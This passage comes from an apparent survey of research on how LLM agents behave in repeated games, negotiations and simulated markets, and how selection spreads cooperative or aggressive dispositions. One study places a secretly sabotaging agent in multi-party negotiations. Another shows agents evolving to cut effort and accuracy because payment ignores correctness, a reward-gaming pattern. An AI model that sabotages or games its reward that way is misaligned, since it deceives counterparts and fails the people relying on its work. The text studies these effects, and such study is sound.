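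When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, matches last 1.33 rounds on average. Against Grim Trigger, always cooperating earns an average of 4 per match, and always defecting earns 5.33. Gemini defected almost every time and grew to 16 copies. The other eight survivors all played a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting. GPT never defected first and had died out by the third phase.

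GPT was more stubborn than Gemini, but it stuck to cooperation. Gemini was harsh mainly when that was to its advantage. A program that always defected would have done as well as Gemini in the short matches but scored poorly against tit-for-tat or Grim Trigger in the long ones.

At a 25% chance of ending, no entrant gained or lost a copy in the tournament with the newer models. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an "equilibrium sweet spot", but rounding could also explain it, because an entrant with two copies gains a third only if it scores about 12% above average and loses one only if it scores about 13% below. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one copy could be chance.

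In the seventh tournament, GPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played against the Bayesian program and a player that moved at random. All three language models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. Claude was the most forgiving, cooperating 63% of the time after an opponent had exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT and 9% for Gemini. Each entrant started with four copies. Gemini and the Bayesian program finished with six each, Claude with five and GPT with three, so there was no simple relation between forgiveness and success.

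### Strategies written in advance

A language model can also write a complete strategy before play begins and then turn it into a program. The program can respond to its opponent's moves, but the rule it follows never changes. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) used this method to study whether competition pushes such agents towards cooperation or conflict. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the procedure with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

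Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three kinds of prompt, and the strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds. The selection stage was a Moran process, a model from biology, with 12 agents. Each agent had one of the three attitudes and drew a random strategy with that attitude for every match. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and each new copy replaced another agent, until all 12 had the same attitude.

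The table shows how often all the agents ended up aggressive across 500 runs for each of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. In the runs with noise, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite.

| Aggressive agents at the start | Expected if payoffs made no difference | Range without noise | Range with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

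Aggressive strategies usually failed because the cooperative ones retaliated. With the plain prompt, Claude's aggressive strategies averaged 1.00 per round against each other, while its cooperative strategies averaged 1.89 against aggressive ones and 2.98 against each other. In a population with eight aggressive agents, an aggressive agent would average about 1.3 and a cooperative one about 2.2. Aggressive agents took over in only 12% of those runs.

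A different prompt, which described the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, made Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative strategies easier to exploit. Those strategies earned about 1.0 against aggressive strategies, which earned 1.3 against each other. Aggressive strategies then took over in 65% of runs from the same starting point. Noise helped aggressive agents in all 12 combinations, probably in part because a flipped move can set two reciprocating players retaliating against each other.

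When Claude criticised and rewrote its own strategies, aggression took over from a majority in 59% of runs instead of 12%. But the rewritten strategies were much less aggressive. They cooperated only 16 percentage points less often than the cooperative strategies, compared with 56 points before, and averaged 2.43 against each other. This fits the view that only moderate firmness survives.

Zúñiga Bolívar tested one set of strategies for each combination, so another set from the same model might do better or worse. Each population also contained strategies from only one model.

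### Larger and more anonymous groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) appears to point the other way. In its simulations, 512 users each had an agent that ran a strategy written in advance by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. The prompt asked for either a selfish strategy or one that served the group. The agents played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64, and users tended to copy the model and attitude of users whose agents had earned more.

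The agents played three games. In the public goods game, players decide whether to contribute to a pool, which doubles and is then divided equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half of the group contributes. In the common pool game, players draw on a shared resource that runs out if they take too much. The table gives the share of users whose agents served the group at the end. Welfare is the total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest possible (100%).

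| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Zúñiga Bolívar describes this study as finding that newer models make outcomes worse, and leaves open why the two sets of results differ. However, the May 2026 version of the study compares three recent models with one another, not with their predecessors. It does show that results get worse in larger groups.

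The design explains why. In a two-player match, a strategy can retaliate against the player who defected. In these groups, an agent sees only how many players cooperated in the previous round, so retaliating harms everyone. An agent also gives up more by cooperating in a large group. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of 4 but only about 3% in a group of 64.

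The collective risk game gives selfish players something like the stubborn player's advantage. If enough others contribute, a selfish player gets the same benefit without contributing. But too many players can try this at once, as happened with the 91% of selfish users in groups of 64.

The two studies also differ in the length of matches and the way agents multiply, so we can't tell how much each difference matters. Of these differences, Willis and colleagues varied only group size on its own. They report that the strength of selection also affected the results, but larger groups had a greater risk of poor outcomes in every version.

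### Choosing a model for an opponent

If language models differ in their dispositions, someone who deploys an agent can choose its disposition by choosing the model. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, tested ten models that anyone can download, from the Granite, Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. The models played each other in five games, with 300 separate single-round games for each pairing.

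One of the games was chicken, where each player dares or swerves and both do worst if both dare. Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96% of its games, while the smaller and larger versions never dared. The 8B version had the lowest average payoff of the ten, at 69.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the smaller version had the highest, at 87.5. Daring gains nothing against an opponent who doesn't know about it in advance, unless that opponent happens to swerve.

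Mammadli and colleagues then added selectors, programs that choose which model to use in each round. With selectors among the opponents, Granite 4.1 8B averaged 78.2, while the smaller version fell to 86.7. This would fit counterparts learning to give way to a stubborn player, but the selectors may have favoured models that seldom dare, whoever they faced.

The table compares three ways of choosing a model. The score, on the same scale, weights payoffs and low running cost equally. The "Opponent known" selector looks up which model did best against that opponent in earlier games. The best learner uses only its own past results, over 300 rounds.

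| Game | Opponent known | Best single model | Best learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 92.8 | 91.9 | 85.1 |
| Two-firm market | 80.7 | 72.6 | 47.7 |
| Stag hunt | 92.2 | 90.9 | 76.1 |
| Sealed-bid auction | 86.7 | 85.8 | 74.8 |
| Dividing a budget among battlefields | 73.0 | 75.1 | 71.2 |

In the four games other than the two-firm market, always using the best single model, the cheap Mistral Nemo 12B, did nearly as well as choosing a model with knowledge of the opponent. The comparison is rough, because the single models also played against selectors, while the selector that knew its opponent faced only single models. The learner lost more while finding the best model by trial and error than it gained from having a choice.

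The best choice still depends on how the other models play. A model that always dares would do best among models that never dare, but it does badly when several others dare too. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest payoff in the two-firm market, while Granite 4.1 3B had the highest in chicken, the auction and the battlefield game.

Mammadli and colleagues also scored each model's disposition on seven measures, such as how often it dared and how much it sold in the two-firm market. They found that two underlying traits, which they interpret as competitiveness and trust in the opponent, account for 69% of the differences between models. But some of the measures also depend on the opponents, such as how often both players cooperated in the stag hunt.

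### Learning about a particular opponent

The learner in that study knew nothing about its opponent except its own results. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can use the full record of earlier negotiations with the same opponent. They had language models haggle over a price or exchange resources. They tried seven prompts, including ones that gave the model a cunning, fully rational or fairness-minded character, and no prompt did best against all the others.

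They also prove that no policy for a single negotiation is best against all opponents. The proof allows for very odd opponents. For example, a seller who deals only with buyers who use one particular phrase would defeat almost any fixed approach.

Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times and could see the whole record, but their results in the last five negotiations were mostly no better than in the first five. Liu and colleagues therefore added a procedure based on fictitious play, in which a player plays the best response to the average of its opponent's past behaviour.

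1. A second language model reads the record, summarises the opponent's habits and imitates it.
2. The agent comes up with several different strategies and a possible next move for each.
3. It plays each move forward against the imitation and makes the one that leads to the best result.

Agents that used this procedure improved significantly over repeated negotiations. With some randomness added, exact fictitious play is a no-regret rule, so it would eventually concede 7 to an opponent who steadily demands 7. The version for language models probably takes longer to concede because its imitation of the opponent is deliberately optimistic. When the opponent's response is uncertain, it predicts one that favours the agent, which encourages the agent to test whether a demand is firm.

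Recognising a difficult opponent is only useful if the agent acts on it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), the same five parties negotiated a series of projects. One party secretly wanted the talks to fail, and others could be honest but hard bargainers. Every deal needed four votes, so the saboteur could block one only if an honest party also refused.

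After each negotiation, the agents rated how much they trusted each other, and only these ratings carried over to the next one. The experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. The agents identified the saboteur within a few negotiations, but made significantly more deals only when the prompt explained how to use the ratings. With that guidance, the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points.

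A high agreement rate can include many bad deals. When GPT-5.4 Mini negotiated without first reasoning step by step, it agreed 99.5% of the time, but Sarker and colleagues classed 67.8% as invalid because a party had accepted less than it would have got with no deal. Such an agent would give in to a stubborn counterpart even when it had a better outside option.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian programs in a game where groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. The Bayesian programs estimated what the chips were worth to other players from the offers those players accepted or refused.

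The Bayesian programs made greedy offers that the other players often rejected, yet their groups achieved 74–80% of the greatest possible gains. In the version with three kinds of chip, people achieved 59% and language models 62%. People made offers that looked fairer, and language models made generous offers that other language models usually accepted.

Rejected offers used up turns, but they also gave the Bayesian programs information about the others, so greed helped them learn. The results don't show that greedy agents would exploit generous ones, because each type played only its own kind. The gains are also group totals, so they don't show how much any individual gained from making greedy offers.

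### Selection in simulations and in use

The simulations differ from one another in what spreads and in what players know about each other. They also differ from a market in which people choose which agents to use.

| Study | What spreads | How success leads to copies | What a player sees of its opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | A language model or classic strategy | Entrants with high scores multiply after each phase | Each opponent's moves in the current match |
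| Zúñiga Bolívar | An attitude | Agents with high payoffs reproduce more often | Each opponent's moves in the current match |
| Willis and colleagues | A language model and an attitude | Users tend to copy better-paid users | How many players cooperated |

Real users may not know how well other people's agents are doing, and a company may choose a model for its price or its skill at other work. A disposition can then spread without anyone choosing it. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* with 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their prompts. The agents solved arithmetic problems for payment, without being told how payment worked. When an agent went bankrupt, a slightly altered copy of a successful agent's prompt replaced its own.

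In one version of the market, an agent got 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent that started with 1,000 units and wrote 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, would go bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that wrote 160 would last until the 17th. Over 25 rounds, the average fell from 309 to 160 tokens and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In a version that fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94%.

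Rewriting the prompts could itself have changed behaviour, so Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version that replaced agents at random. Accuracy tended to rise in that version, so the fall to 10% came from selection. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), an earlier study of selection in a game about giving, had no such comparison. It notes that each of its populations used a single base model, while real ones will probably be mixed.

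Bargaining could change in the same way. If agents are penalized for every word they write, selection might favour those that accept the first offer, or those that make one demand and refuse to discuss it. The arithmetic experiment can't show which, because its agents never dealt with one another.

The speed of adaptation also matters. In the simulations of hosts and symbionts, the side that evolved more slowly got the larger share. In the tournaments, a language model could adjust during a match but remembered nothing afterwards. An agent in use can also change when its user rewrites the prompt or its developer releases a new version. Some dispositions seem to survive a new version. Starting from equal numbers and with the plain prompt, aggression took over in 2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4% for its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 2% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 14% for the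 older GPT-4o.

When many users deploy the same model, a counterpart that can identify the model can use what others have learned about it. A model known to dare 96% of the time could gain from opponents it had never met, as a stubborn player with a public record does. A model known to forgive exploitation would attract more of it. In the experiments of Mammadli and colleagues, players never saw which model their opponent was using. Hiding a model's name may not hide its disposition, however, as shown by the agents described earlier that were trained to infer their co-players' types from their moves.

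Users may also find it hard to change models. Willis and colleagues leave out brand loyalty and switching costs, both of which would let an unsuccessful disposition last longer. The agents in the tournaments could not change counterparts, because everyone had to play everyone else. If cooperators could have refused harsh opponents, Gemini might have found fewer partners in the long matches. In matches averaging 1.33 rounds, the harm would usually be done before anyone had a reason to leave.
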